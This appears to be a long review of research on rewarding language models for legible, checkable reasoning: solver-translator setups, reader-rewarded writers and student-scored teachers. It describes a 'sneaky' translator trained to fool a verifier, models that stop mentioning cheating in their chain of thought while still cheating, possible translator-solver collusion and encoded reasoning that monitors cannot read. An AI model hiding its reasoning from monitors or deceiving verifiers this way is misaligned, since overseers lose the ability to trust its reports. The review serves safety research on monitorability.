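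The models are small and old (Llama-2 is from 2023 and Qwen2 from 2024), and the problems are easy by current standards. The translator was also the same size as the solver. On harder problems, a translator may not understand the solution it has to explain, and these results don't show what it would do then.

### One problem before and after training

Kim and Lee give little evidence on whether the translator's text became clearer. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. Their other evidence is sample outputs and their own observation that the faithful translator's text generally became shorter and more structured. In a preliminary run with a verifier a third of the size, they saw only limited improvement.

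In their published example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The trained solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42 and answers 168. Before training, the faithful translator rewrites this as five steps with headings, two of which only restate the problem, and ends with the same addition. After eight rounds of training, it states yesterday's 42 books, calculates today's 126, and writes "Answer: 168" without showing the addition.

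The sneaky translator also changed. Its first attempt reaches the correct total, then adds 42 again to get 210, and ends with the claim that the verifier "will be absolutely convinced". By the eighth round, it gives the same two steps as the faithful translator, in almost the same words, but answers 126. Those steps fit the wrong answer better than the right one. To tell which final text is correct, a reader has to notice that the question asks for a total and do the sum unaided.

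Most people would fill this gap easily, and a single example can't show how common such gaps are. But the faithful translator was prompted to explain every step without logical leaps, and training still produced a leap because the reward didn't enforce that instruction. If the verifier could do the addition itself, the missing step need not have lowered the shorter text's score, and the correct total on the last line would have been stated but not explained. A reader swap or a trial with people could show whether the shorter texts help anyone else.

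### Faithful to the answer, not the reasoning

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful when its final answer matches the solver's. Researchers who study chains of thought usually use a stricter definition. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call a trace faithful when it reflects what the model relied on to reach its answer. They argue that final answers alone are little help in diagnosing the process that produced them.

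Suppose a farm has ten animals, all chickens or cows, with 28 legs between them. A solver might try one cow, then two, then three, and stop at four because that gives 28 legs. A translator could write the equation 4c + 2(10 − c) = 28, where c is the number of cows, and solve it to get c = 4. This translation is faithful in Kim and Lee's sense and easy to check, but the solver never used the equation. Although the prompt asks the translator to follow the solver's reasoning exactly, the reward compares only the answers.

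The switch does no harm to checking the answer. A proof is valid however its author found the result, and Kirchner and colleagues define legibility without regard to how the prover reasoned. They argue that in high-stakes settings, correctness matters more than understanding the model. This works as long as the written argument is complete, which it is for the farm problem but not in the trained translator's library solution.

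However, the translation is a poor guide to how the solver works. Someone who read the algebra might expect the solver to handle ten million animals, but the solver tries each number in turn, which would take far too long. If the solver had found the answer in a file it was not supposed to open, a translator could still supply a correct derivation, and a monitor reading only the translation would think the work was honest. Even well-meant editing can remove false starts and contradictions that would have shown a reader that the solver was unsure.

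*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a stricter test, which scores a chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and separately for coverage. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output. The library solution would probably score well on legibility and lose points on coverage. The farm algebra could get full marks on both, because a judge who sees only a complete argument can't tell that the solver used a different method. Comparing the translation with the solver's own working would reveal the switch, but that working may also be incomplete. Korbak and colleagues stress that a chain of thought leaves out some of the computation behind an answer.

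Solutions that reach the same answer can also differ in how well a reader learns from them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had the model Qwen3-8B write solutions to the same 935 problems under two conditions. In one it saw only the problem, and in the other it also saw the correct answer and was asked for reasoning that led to it. They kept only solutions with correct answers and trained copies of the model on each set. On a test of competition mathematics, the copies trained on ordinary solutions scored 95.1%, and those trained on solutions written towards a known answer scored 78.9%.

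The harm came mainly from telling the model to reach a given conclusion, which led it to state the answer early and argue backwards from it. Seeing the answer did little harm by itself. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, the score recovered to 90.7%, and with two more neutral instructions it came within about a point of the score for ordinary solutions.

Kim and Lee's translator is also instructed to end with a given answer. The parallel is loose, because the translator has the solver's steps to work from and writes for a checker rather than a student. Still, these results are a reason to test translated solutions before using them for distillation. Checking only the final answers would not be enough, because all the harmful solutions would have passed that test.

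### Whether a translator protects the solver's reasoning

Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding only the output may not protect the chain of thought that precedes it, because the same weights usually produce both. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes experiments by Marks and colleagues that support this warning. A model penalised during training for mentioning its cheating in the output could also stop mentioning it in its chain of thought while continuing to cheat.

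Marks and colleagues call this feedback spillover and describe two forms. In parametric spillover, the model learns to avoid certain content in its output, and this carries over to its reasoning because the same weights produce both. Conditional spillover occurs because the output is conditioned on the reasoning. A chain of thought that doesn't mention cheating tends to lead to an output that doesn't either, so rewarding clean outputs also favours clean-looking reasoning. Schulz considers it unclear whether such indirect pressure could produce encoded reasoning, which outsiders cannot read.

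Kim and Lee's design blocks both routes from the verifier's reward to the solver, because the solver has its own weights and they are frozen. Separate weights alone would block only the parametric route. If developers kept training the solver with a reward based on the translated text, reasoning that translated into something presentable would get a higher reward, and conditional spillover would return. A milder version could arise if they used the translations to decide which solvers to keep.

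Freezing the solver also can't undo the effects of its earlier training. Korbak and colleagues note that long training on final answers alone may make reasoning less readable as English. The original working is still the better text for a monitor that can read it, because the translation was trained directly to convince. If the working becomes unreadable, the monitor has to depend on the translation, and the main danger is then a translation that is plausible but inaccurate.

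Schulz proposes a way to train a translator for that situation but has not tested it. The translator would read the solver's chain of thought and answer and write a readable version. Its reward would be the probability that a checkpoint of the solver from before reinforcement learning assigns to that version followed by the solver's answer. Text that the earlier checkpoint can't understand would score badly, as would reasoning that points to a different answer. But Schulz concedes that this probability may not capture what the solver did. In the farm example, the earlier checkpoint might well assign a higher probability to the algebra than to the trial and error. The translator might also collude with the solver, because it begins as a copy of the solver and might share any tendency to conceal something. Starting from the earlier checkpoint would reduce that risk, but the translator then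 wouldn't already know the solver's code.

To test whether such a translator recovers the real reasoning, Schulz suggests first teaching a model a simple code that replaces some words with others. The experimenters would know what each coded word stood for, so they could check the translation against the reasoning as well as the final answer.

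## Rewarding reasoning that a smaller model can finish

The verifiers in the previous two sections only score a finished solution, but a reader can also test reasoning by using it. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee and colleagues cut a large model's solution short, had a smaller model finish it, and rewarded the large model when the smaller one reached the right answer. The large model became more accurate and more consistent than one trained on correct answers alone. But they used only one reader, the small model from training, to measure how well the text helps a reader. When they trained with a reader from another model family instead, most of the large model's own gain disappeared.

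### From a cut solution to a reward

The writer in the main experiment is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model with about 7 billion parameters. The reader is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The writer first solves a problem in full. The training program then cuts the solution off at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length. The reader receives the problem and the shortened solution and continues to an answer, once per solution. The reader's parameters never change.

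The reward has three terms:

R = a × A + t × T + F

A is 1 if the writer's final answer is right and 0 otherwise, T is the same for the reader's answer, and F rewards correct formatting. Training on correctness alone sets a to 1 and t to 0. Lee and colleagues set a to 0.1 and t to 1.0, so the reader's success counts ten times as much as the writer's.

As an invented example, take the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but 6 numbers are in both groups, so the answer is 47. Suppose the writer produces four solutions (the real training used eight per problem), all with correct formatting:

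- Solution 1 finds the three counts and combines them correctly. The cut falls just before the final subtraction, which the reader does.
- Solution 2 lists every number and counts them correctly. The cut falls in the middle of the list, and the reader loses count.
- Solution 3 finds the three counts but makes a slip in the last line. The cut removes the slip, and the reader finishes correctly.
- Solution 4 forgets the overlap, and so does the reader.

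The last two columns show each reward after group relative policy optimisation has adjusted it for the group.

| Solution | Writer's answer | Reader's answer | Reward (without F) | Adjusted reward | Adjusted reward, correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 47 | 1.1 | +1.09 | +1 |
| 2 | 47 | 46 | 0.1 | −0.90 | +1 |
| 3 | 48 | 47 | 1.0 | +0.90 | −1 |
| 4 | 53 | 53 | 0 | −1.09 | −1 |

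Rewarding the reader's result reverses the verdicts on solutions 2 and 3. Training makes solution 2 less likely because it is hard to continue, even though it is correct. Solution 3 is wrong but has a useful beginning, so training makes all of it more likely, including the slip at the end that the reader never saw. With a different random cut, the reader might have finished solution 2 correctly, so a single result is a noisy measure of the text.

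Giving the writer's own correctness a small weight reduces its influence only when the reader's results differ within the group. If the reader had finished all four solutions correctly, the rewards would be 1.1, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0. The adjustment would turn these into +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same values as in correctness-only training.

When a persuasive mistake leads the reader to a wrong answer, the writer gets nothing from the part of the reward based on that answer, which is an advantage over rewarding approval alone. But the writer still gets full credit for flawed text if the reader notices an error and corrects it.

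### What the writer gained

The main tests measure the writer without a reader. Lee and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each problem. They report the average accuracy and, as their measure of consistency, the accuracy of a majority vote, which takes the most common of the 64 answers.

| Test | Accuracy: starting model | Correctness only | With reader reward | Majority vote: starting model | Correctness only | With reader reward |
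|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
| GSM8K | 89.1 | 89.4 | 92.0 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 46.2 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 67.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 21.1 |

The 3,000 training problems were among the harder ones in the collection that includes MATH-500. GSM8K contains easier school problems, and the other two tests are harder American competitions. The writer also improved on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, scoring 34.8% against 33.0% for correctness-only training.

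Training was also faster. On MATH-500, the writer reached 76.2% after 40 steps, while correctness-only training needed 100. Running the reader added about 7% to the computation in each step, so correctness-only training used about 2.3 times as much computation overall to reach the same score.

Several of these gains are small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so its 3.2-point accuracy gain is about one problem. On MATH-500, a second table in the same paper lists correctness-only training at 76.8%, which would reduce the accuracy gain from 0.8 points to 0.2. The abstract reports a 3.6-point gain on MATH-500 for a vote over 64 samples, but the results show that gain for 16 samples and a 2.0-point gain for 64. Lee and colleagues repeated the sampling three times but report no repeats of the training.

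The gain in the 64-sample vote also depended on the weights. With both weights at 1.0, accuracy was again 77.0%, but the 64-sample vote scored 82.0%, slightly below correctness-only training, while the 16-sample vote scored 83.2%. Since adding more votes usually helps, this drop suggests that differences of about a point on this measure may be noise.

### Learning faster without writing more clearly

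A writer could improve in all these ways without becoming clearer. When all eight of the writer's solutions to a problem are wrong, training that rewards only correctness gives it nothing to learn from. But the reader may still reach the right answer from the beginnings of some of those solutions, and this shows the writer which beginnings were promising.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, obtained similar gains for this kind of reason. They reward each step of a solution by how much it changes another model's chance of finishing correctly:

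reward for a step = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

Setlur and colleagues add this to the usual reward for a correct answer, and train a separate model to predict the chances. Accuracy was more than 6 percentage points higher than when only the final answer was rewarded, and training needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. They attribute these gains mainly to better exploration. They don't claim that the text became clearer, and they argue that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer.

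Both methods also preserved variety. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the starting model solved 95.2% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in 64 attempts. Training on correctness alone reduced this to 92.2%, while training with the reader reward left it at 95.0%. Setlur and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on final answers alone did worse than the starting model when given 64 or more attempts, and that their step reward avoided this loss.

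Results from Setlur and colleagues show why a weaker reader can be useful to a stronger writer. A very capable model can finish from almost any point, and a very weak one fails from almost any point, so neither outcome is much evidence of whether the last step helped. When they rewarded steps by a strong model's absolute chance of success, the writer learned to rephrase the question without solving it. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a 2-billion-parameter model was the best reader for writers of both 2 and 9 billion parameters.

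Lee and colleagues don't report results with a frozen copy of the 7B starting model as the reader, which would have tested this explanation. If the gains had been just as large with that reader, they would not have depended on writing for a weaker one.

### Where the answer falls in the text

In a separate measurement, Lee and colleagues tested directly whether the text helps a reader. They cut off solutions to MATH-500 problems at points from 10% to 90% of the way through and had the 3B reader finish them. At every cutoff, the reader did better with text from the writer trained on the reader reward than with text from the writer trained only for correctness. Late in correctness-only training, the reader's success fell even though the writer's own accuracy stayed level. Similarly, Kirchner and colleagues found that training for correct answers alone made solutions harder for people to check.

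Part of the reader's advantage could come from seeing the answer. The program cuts the writer's full output, which includes the answer, and doesn't remove the answer if it falls before the cut. If the answer first appears at a fraction f of the way through the text, then for f between 0.3 and 0.9:

chance that the reader sees the answer = (0.9 − f) / 0.6

Suppose a 500-word solution reaches its answer after 400 words. Then f is 0.8, and the reader sees the answer one time in six. If the writer adds 300 words of checking at the end, f falls to 0.5 and the reader sees the answer two times in three, although the first 400 words are unchanged. The writer can therefore raise its reward by reaching the answer sooner or by writing more after it. The reader always sees an answer that appears in the first 30% of the text.

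Lee and colleagues don't report where answers appeared or whether solutions grew longer, so the size of this effect is unknown. Leakage is probably not the whole explanation. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that when readers could continue reasoning from other models' AIME solutions, they usually first succeeded before the answer appeared. But the models that wrote those solutions weren't rewarded for leaking answers. Cutting each solution just before its answer first appears, as Roytburg and colleagues did, would have measured how much of the benefit remained.

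Stating intermediate results early is harder to classify. In the counting example, if the writer opens with 33, 20 and 6, the reader only has to do simple arithmetic. That would also help a person, as long as the text explains what the numbers mean.

Neither kind of early disclosure directly explains the writer's own higher scores, because it had to find the answer itself in those tests. Early disclosure mainly casts doubt on the claim that the writer's reasoning became easier for another model to continue.

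### Training with other readers

Lee and colleagues repeated the training with two other readers, a smaller Qwen model and a Llama model from Meta. The scores are again for the 7B Qwen writer working alone on MATH-500.

| Reader used in training | Accuracy | Majority vote of 16 | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (correctness only) | 76.2 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.0 | 83.8 | 84.2 |
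| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.6 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 74.0 | 81.2 | 82.0 |

The smaller Qwen reader gave the best accuracy but little improvement in the 64-sample vote. With the Llama reader, accuracy was 2.2 points lower than with no reader, and only the 16-sample vote clearly improved. Lee and colleagues conclude that stronger readers tend to make the writer more consistent. That fits the two Qwen models, which score 41.0 and 49.4 on the developer's own maths tests (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024). But it doesn't explain why a 3B Llama reader did worse than a 1.5B Qwen reader. The Llama model may be weaker at maths, or the difference in model family may matter.

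Lee and colleagues also trained an 8B Llama writer with the same 3B Llama reader. The writer's 64-sample vote rose to 63.4%, compared with 59.8% for correctness-only training, but its accuracy was 45.0%, compared with 50.0%. With the Llama reader, accuracy was therefore lower for both writers, while the 64-sample vote was better only for the Llama writer. This is weak evidence that the benefit depends on the writer and reader coming from the same model family, because only one run was reported per pairing.

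Sharing a model family with the writer could help the reader even without a private code. Models in one family learn from similar data, so the reader may easily continue reasoning written in the other model's usual style. The two Qwen models may also have memorized the same problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found strong signs that Qwen2.5 models had already been trained on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for more than half of MATH-500. A few lines from a Qwen writer might therefore help a Qwen reader recall a memorized solution, but be much less useful to a model that has to work the problem out.

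None of these experiments is a reader swap, because each reader took part in the training it was used to study. Lee and colleagues had three versions of the 7B writer and three readers, and could have given each writer's text to the two readers it had not trained with, but they report transfer only to the 3B Qwen reader. Their results don't show whether the writer learned to reason in a way that other models can continue or one that suits a single related model.

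### What freezing the reader prevents

Lee and colleagues freeze the reader, so the writer and reader cannot develop a private code by learning together, as the speaker and listener did in Lazaridou and colleagues' work. The writer can benefit only from the ways the reader already responds to text.

Some of those responses may be peculiar to that reader. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) trained a speaker to describe one of three pictures of coloured shapes to a frozen listener. The speaker could use about 51,000 words and word fragments. It succeeded 98% of the time with this listener, but 37% of the time with a listener trained separately, where guessing would give 33%. Only 1% of its output came from the vocabulary of the ordinary descriptions of the shapes. The frozen listener gave confident answers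 to messages unlike any it had seen, and the speaker had found messages that produced the right answers.

The speaker still scored 94% on new pictures with the listener it was trained with. Success on new problems with the same reader is therefore no evidence that a text will work for other readers. But Lee and colleagues ran this kind of test on MATH-500.

Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging the judgements of up to 30 frozen listeners. The listeners had learned from different data and tended to disagree about strange messages, so a message had to make sense to many of them to earn a high reward. This narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar listeners, and the share of ordinary descriptive words rose to 48%. Macina and colleagues trained their tutor with one frozen student. They warn that a tutor can overfit to that student's failures and recommend training with a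 varied group of students.

Lee and colleagues' writer has much less freedom to drift. It starts as a fluent language model, is still rewarded in part for its own correct answers, and is penalised slightly for moving away from its original behaviour. Such a penalty can reduce drift without preventing it. When Lazaridou and colleagues added one to a captioning model that was training jointly with a listener, people's scores rose from 62% to 69%, still below the 78% they achieved with captions from the original model. Lee and colleagues' tests would not detect a mild fit to the reader's habits, though their writer is unlikely to have produced anything as strange as Wang and colleagues' speaker did.

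### A related method with unfamiliar readers

In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did change the reader after training. Their writer, a 1.7B Qwen3 model, takes turns with a frozen copy of its original self to extend a shared chain of thought. The copy gives the final answer, and only the writer is trained on whether that answer is right. After training, they replaced the copy with a stronger model that had not been involved in the training. The table shows how a 4B Qwen3 model did with different partners on 128 maths questions and 128 logical reasoning questions.

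| Partner of the 4B reader | Maths | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 81.2 |
| Untrained 1.7B model | 93.0 | 79.7 |
| 1.7B model trained on correctness alone | 89.8 | 79.6 |
| 1.7B model trained with a frozen partner | 96.1 | 82.8 |

The writer trained with a partner hardly helped the new reader, which got one fewer maths question right and two more reasoning questions. But with the writer trained on correctness alone, the reader got nine fewer maths questions right, so the benefit of training with a partner did carry over to a model outside the training. That benefit may come from practice rather than clearer text. Only the partner-trained writer had practised taking over another model's reasoning halfway through, and this alone could have made it less disruptive.

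Liang and colleagues also trained a much larger writer, Inkling-Small, in the same way and paired it with models from other families on 96 abstract puzzles. Kimi K2.6 gained 11.5 percentage points, and Nemotron 3 Ultra gained 17.7 or 5.2 depending on its settings. These results are the strongest signs in this line of work that a benefit can carry over to other model families. However, the test didn't compare Inkling-Small with an untrained partner or one trained on correctness alone. Some of the gain could also come from the procedure, which closed the paired models' reasoning and asked for an answer, while a model working alone had to reach one by itself. The new readers were also stronger than the reader used in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a weaker one would benefit.

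### Whether the reasoning became interpretable

Lee and colleagues write in their abstract that the reward encourages reasoning that is "stable, interpretable, and genuinely generalizable". Their evidence for "interpretable" is one pair of solutions to the same problem, which is to express a double sum of 1/(j + k)³ in terms of two simpler sums, p and q. Both solutions group the terms by n = j + k and correctly reach p − q.

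The paper presents the solution from correctness-only training as inconsistent and the other solution as coherent. The inconsistency is slight. After replacing j + k with n, the first solution writes (j + k)³ again in one line, then returns to n³ and continues correctly. This could briefly confuse a reader, but the argument is otherwise the same in both solutions, and the first has numbered steps with headings, which some people might find easier to follow.

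Lee and colleagues did not have people or a separate model judge how clear the solutions were. The reader's success is a poor substitute for such judgments, because a model can continue correctly from text that a person would find cryptic, and can sometimes solve the problem without using the text.

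## Teachers rewarded by how well a student predicts the solution

Cetin and colleagues use a finer measure than Lee and colleagues, who recorded only whether their smaller model reached the right answer. They reward a teacher when its explanation makes a student model more likely to predict the correct solution, and subtract a penalty for steps to which the student would have assigned low probability. Without the penalty, the teacher learned to copy out the solution. Students trained on explanations from a teacher that had been trained with the penalty did slightly better on new problems than students trained on reasoning from a much larger model.

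### Explaining a known solution

Cetin and colleagues give the teacher a problem and its full worked solution and have it write the reasoning that connects them. The training program then places this explanation between the problem and the solution, where a student's own chain of thought would go. The program records only the probability that the student assigns to each successive token (a word or part of a word), without having the student write anything. Every explanation therefore gets a graded score, even on problems that neither model could solve alone.

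The teacher starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It first trains briefly on edited reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, to learn the format. It then trains by reinforcement learning for 125 steps on just under 17,000 maths and coding problems, writing 64 explanations per problem. A scoring student supplies the reward. This student is another 7B Qwen model that had already trained on R1's traces, and its parameters stay fixed. After training, the teacher writes explanations for the same problems, and new students learn from them by distillation.

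### The two parts of the reward

The first part measures how well the scoring student predicts the solution after reading the explanation:

solution score = average log probability of the solution's tokens + α × the lowest log probability among them

A log probability is 0 when the student is certain of a token and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. An average of −0.05 corresponds to a typical probability of 95% per token, and an average of −0.40 to 67%.

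The second part looks at the explanation itself. At each token, it compares the teacher's predictions (P), made with the solution in view, with the student's predictions (Q), made from the problem and the explanation so far. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D = sum over all possible next tokens of P × log(P / Q)

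penalty = average D + α × the largest D

reward = solution score − λ × penalty

If the teacher is certain of a token and the student gives it a 5% probability, D is about 3.0. If the student gives it 74%, D is 0.3.

Suppose a teacher has to explain why 47 of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. One explanation just repeats the solution, and another counts the multiples step by step. If we assign the two explanations made-up scores, the weight λ determines which one training favours.

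| Explanation | Solution score | Penalty | Reward if λ = 0 | Reward if λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the solution | −0.05 | 3.0 | −0.05 | −0.65 |
| Works step by step | −0.40 | 0.3 | −0.40 | −0.46 |

Repeating the solution helps the student predict it more than the stepwise text does, so repetition scores higher when there is no penalty. The stepwise text scores higher for any λ above about 0.13. Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3 and α to 0.01, which made the parts of the reward roughly equal at the start of training.

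The reward includes the lowest and largest values because an average can hide a single bad token. If one token in a 1,000-token explanation leaks the answer and has a D of 3.0, while every other token has a D of 0.1, the average rises only from 0.100 to 0.103. The largest D rises from 0.1 to 3.0, which adds 0.029 to the penalty even at the small weight of 0.01. Padding the text with predictable sentences would dilute the average further but would not change the largest value. However, this protection covers only the worst token, so once a text contains one very improbable step, a second adds almost nothing to the penalty.

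The penalty also discourages the early answers that Lee, Lee and colleagues found in models reasoning towards a known conclusion. A student that has seen only the problem would give a low probability to the answer appearing in the first line, so putting it there incurs a large penalty. But a brilliant idea is improbable too, and the penalty doesn't distinguish it from a leaked answer. The teacher can reduce the penalty for such a step by first writing the smaller steps that lead up to it, which is the behaviour Cetin and colleagues want. It can also avoid the step and stay close to what the student would have written anyway.

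### What the teacher wrote without the penalty

Cetin and colleagues trained two more teachers, one without the penalty and one without the lowest and largest values. The table shows how 7B students trained on each teacher's text scored on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science questions.

| Training text | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
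| None | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| Edited R1 traces | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| Teacher with the full reward | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| Teacher without the penalty | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |
| Teacher without lowest and largest values | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 |

The teacher without the penalty leaked the solution by copying it. In one sample problem, the task is to work out how many sheets of paper a person needs to print N pages double-sided. The teacher filled the space for reasoning with the solution it had been shown, including its headings and code. This made the solution easy for the scoring student to predict, since language models readily repeat what they have just read. But the new students learned nothing from it that they could use on other problems, and they ended up worse than the model they started from.

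When the reward left out the lowest and largest values, the explanations grew to almost twice the length of R1's. In the printing example, the teacher finds the right formula, then tests it on one page, two pages, three pages and so on, and later returns to one page several times. Each check is easy to predict, so it lowers the average penalty without explaining anything more. The full reward limited this padding, although the teacher's explanations were still 39% longer than R1's on average.

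The sample from the fully rewarded teacher is almost word for word the R1 trace for the same problem, though Cetin and colleagues present it to illustrate how their teacher adds checks that R1 left out. The teacher had trained on traces from that collection, so it may have memorised this one. Other excerpts fit the claim better. The R1 traces that scored worst under the reward included humorous asides and appeals to a calculator, which the student doesn't have, and the teacher's versions replaced these with extra verification.

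### What the new students learned

The new students took their tests without any explanation in view, so copying can't account for their scores. With all 17,000 examples, the 7B student averaged 49.5, against 46.6 for one trained on R1's traces, the best earlier method. A 32B student averaged 73.2, against 71.5. The gap was wider with only 1,000 examples, at 47.4 against 42.4 for the 7B student and 71.4 against 65.6 for the 32B one.

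These leads are weaker evidence than they look. Each student answered each question only once, and one extra correct answer on AIME accounts for 1.1 points of the 32B student's 1.8-point lead. On a separate set of programming problems, the 7B student did slightly worse with the new explanations than with R1's (34.6 against 36.1). The 32B student also had extra help, because the team generated up to 16 explanations per problem for it and picked one that fitted within the length limit.

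A separate experiment gives better evidence that the reward tracks teaching quality. Cetin and colleagues took the teacher as it was just before reinforcement learning, generated 16 explanations for every problem, and ranked them by reward. They then trained a separate student on the set of explanations at each rank. The correlation between a set's rank and its student's score was above 0.89. The top-ranked set alone gave 90% of the improvement from R1's traces.

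That last figure also shows how much the teacher depended on its first phase, when it learned from R1. The countdown task was a fairer test of the reward because R1's traces did not cover it. The task gives a few numbers and asks for an arithmetic expression that combines them to reach a target. The teacher wrote explanations for 16,000 such problems without further training. A student that learned from them beat a model trained directly on the task by reinforcement learning, which scored 50.8%, so the teacher can evidently do more than repeat R1's traces.

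None of this shows that the explanations make sense to a reader. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained small models from scratch on the traces of a formal problem-solving program, then replaced the traces with ones unrelated to the problem. Performance stayed about the same, and it improved on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Those models are much simpler than Qwen, but the result shows that a student can gain from text that looks like reasoning for reasons other than its meaning. The teacher without the penalty failed, but its text lacked both sound intermediate steps and the usual form of a reasoning trace, so its failure doesn't show which of the two a student needs.

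### How much was fitted to Qwen

The student used for scoring had as many parameters as the teacher and lacked only the solution, so the experiment doesn't show that the reward would produce text a less capable model could follow.

It does offer some evidence against a private code. The 32B student took no part in the teacher's training and has more than four times as many parameters as the scoring student, yet it also benefited. A signal that depended on the exact parameters of one 7B model would probably not have helped the 32B student.

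But every model that wrote, scored or learned from the new explanations belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, and the penalty pulls the text towards what a Qwen model would have written. Some of the advantage over R1, which has a different style, could therefore come from familiar wording. *Hint Tuning* (2026) observed this effect directly when a model learned better from its own traces than from those of the more capable R1. Related models can even pick up traits from training data unrelated to those traits, so success within one family is a weak test. Cetin and colleagues did find that the reward hardly changed with a different scoring student, but that student was the same Qwen model with less training on reasoning.

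Training a Llama student on both sets of text would have been a more informative reader swap. If the advantage over R1 had disappeared, style would probably have been the cause. The team also didn't ask people to read the explanations.

### Small students and strong teachers

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave the same text to student models from two families. They collected four sets of solutions to 7,500 maths problems. Two sets came from 32B Qwen models, one of which reasons at length and revises its work while the other answers briefly. The other two came from a 72B and a 3B Qwen model. They trained ten students on each set separately. The table gives the average score of nine of them on five maths tests.

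| Student | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
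| Llama 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Short reasoning was better for students with up to 3B parameters, and long reasoning was better for larger ones. The change happened at about the same size in both model families, so the cause is more likely to be the student's ability than something specific to Qwen.

The evidence on teacher size is weaker. Li and colleagues conclude that small students learn better from small teachers, but this holds only for the three smallest students, and both 3B students did marginally better with the 72B teacher. Some other differences are also close to noise. The 3B Qwen student scored 3.1 points higher with short reasoning, but two AIME problems account for 1.3 of those points. The 8B Llama student scored well below the 3B one on the same text from the 72B teacher, so student size can't be the only thing that matters.

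Prior knowledge seems to partly explain why long reasoning hurts small students, since a 1.5B Qwen model specialised in mathematics lost much less from it than the general 1.5B model did. Small students may also learn the style of long reasoning without being able to carry it through. After training on long traces, the words whose likelihood had shifted most were ones like "wait" and "But". *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) found that repetition caused over 60% of the wrong answers from a 1.5B model trained on long R1 traces. A model that repeats itself until it reaches its output limit may have learned more from the training text than its score suggests.

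A small amount of difficult text still helped. When Li and colleagues trained the 3B Qwen student on one part long reasoning to four parts short, it scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone.

Cetin and colleagues' explanations were longer than R1's, and their smallest student had 7B parameters, about the size at which long reasoning starts to help in Li and colleagues' results. A 1.5B student might well have gained less from them. If a 1.5B student had also scored the teacher's explanations, it would presumably have assigned low probability to more of the steps and pushed the teacher towards simpler text, but nobody has tried this.

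### Teachers that continue a student's own reasoning

Another way to fit the teaching to the student is to begin from what the student writes. In on-policy distillation, the student attempts a problem and the teacher scores the attempt token by token:

feedback on a token = log probability under the teacher − log probability under the student

Training makes tokens that receive positive feedback more likely. The teacher's probabilities depend on everything the student has written so far, including its mistakes, so a teacher misled by those mistakes gives poor feedback.

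In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher can learn to cope with a student's partial solutions. They cut off solutions by a 1.7B Qwen3 student partway through and trained a 4B Qwen3 teacher to finish them, rewarding it when it reached the right answer. This reverses Lee and colleagues' arrangement, and the reward doesn't depend on the student's success. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the teacher on whole problems.

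| Teacher | Accuracy alone | Accuracy from the student's partial work | Student's accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8 | 53.7 | 40.0 |
| Trained on whole problems | 61.6 | 54.2 | 39.4 |
| Trained on the student's partial work | 60.2 | 56.7 | 41.3 |

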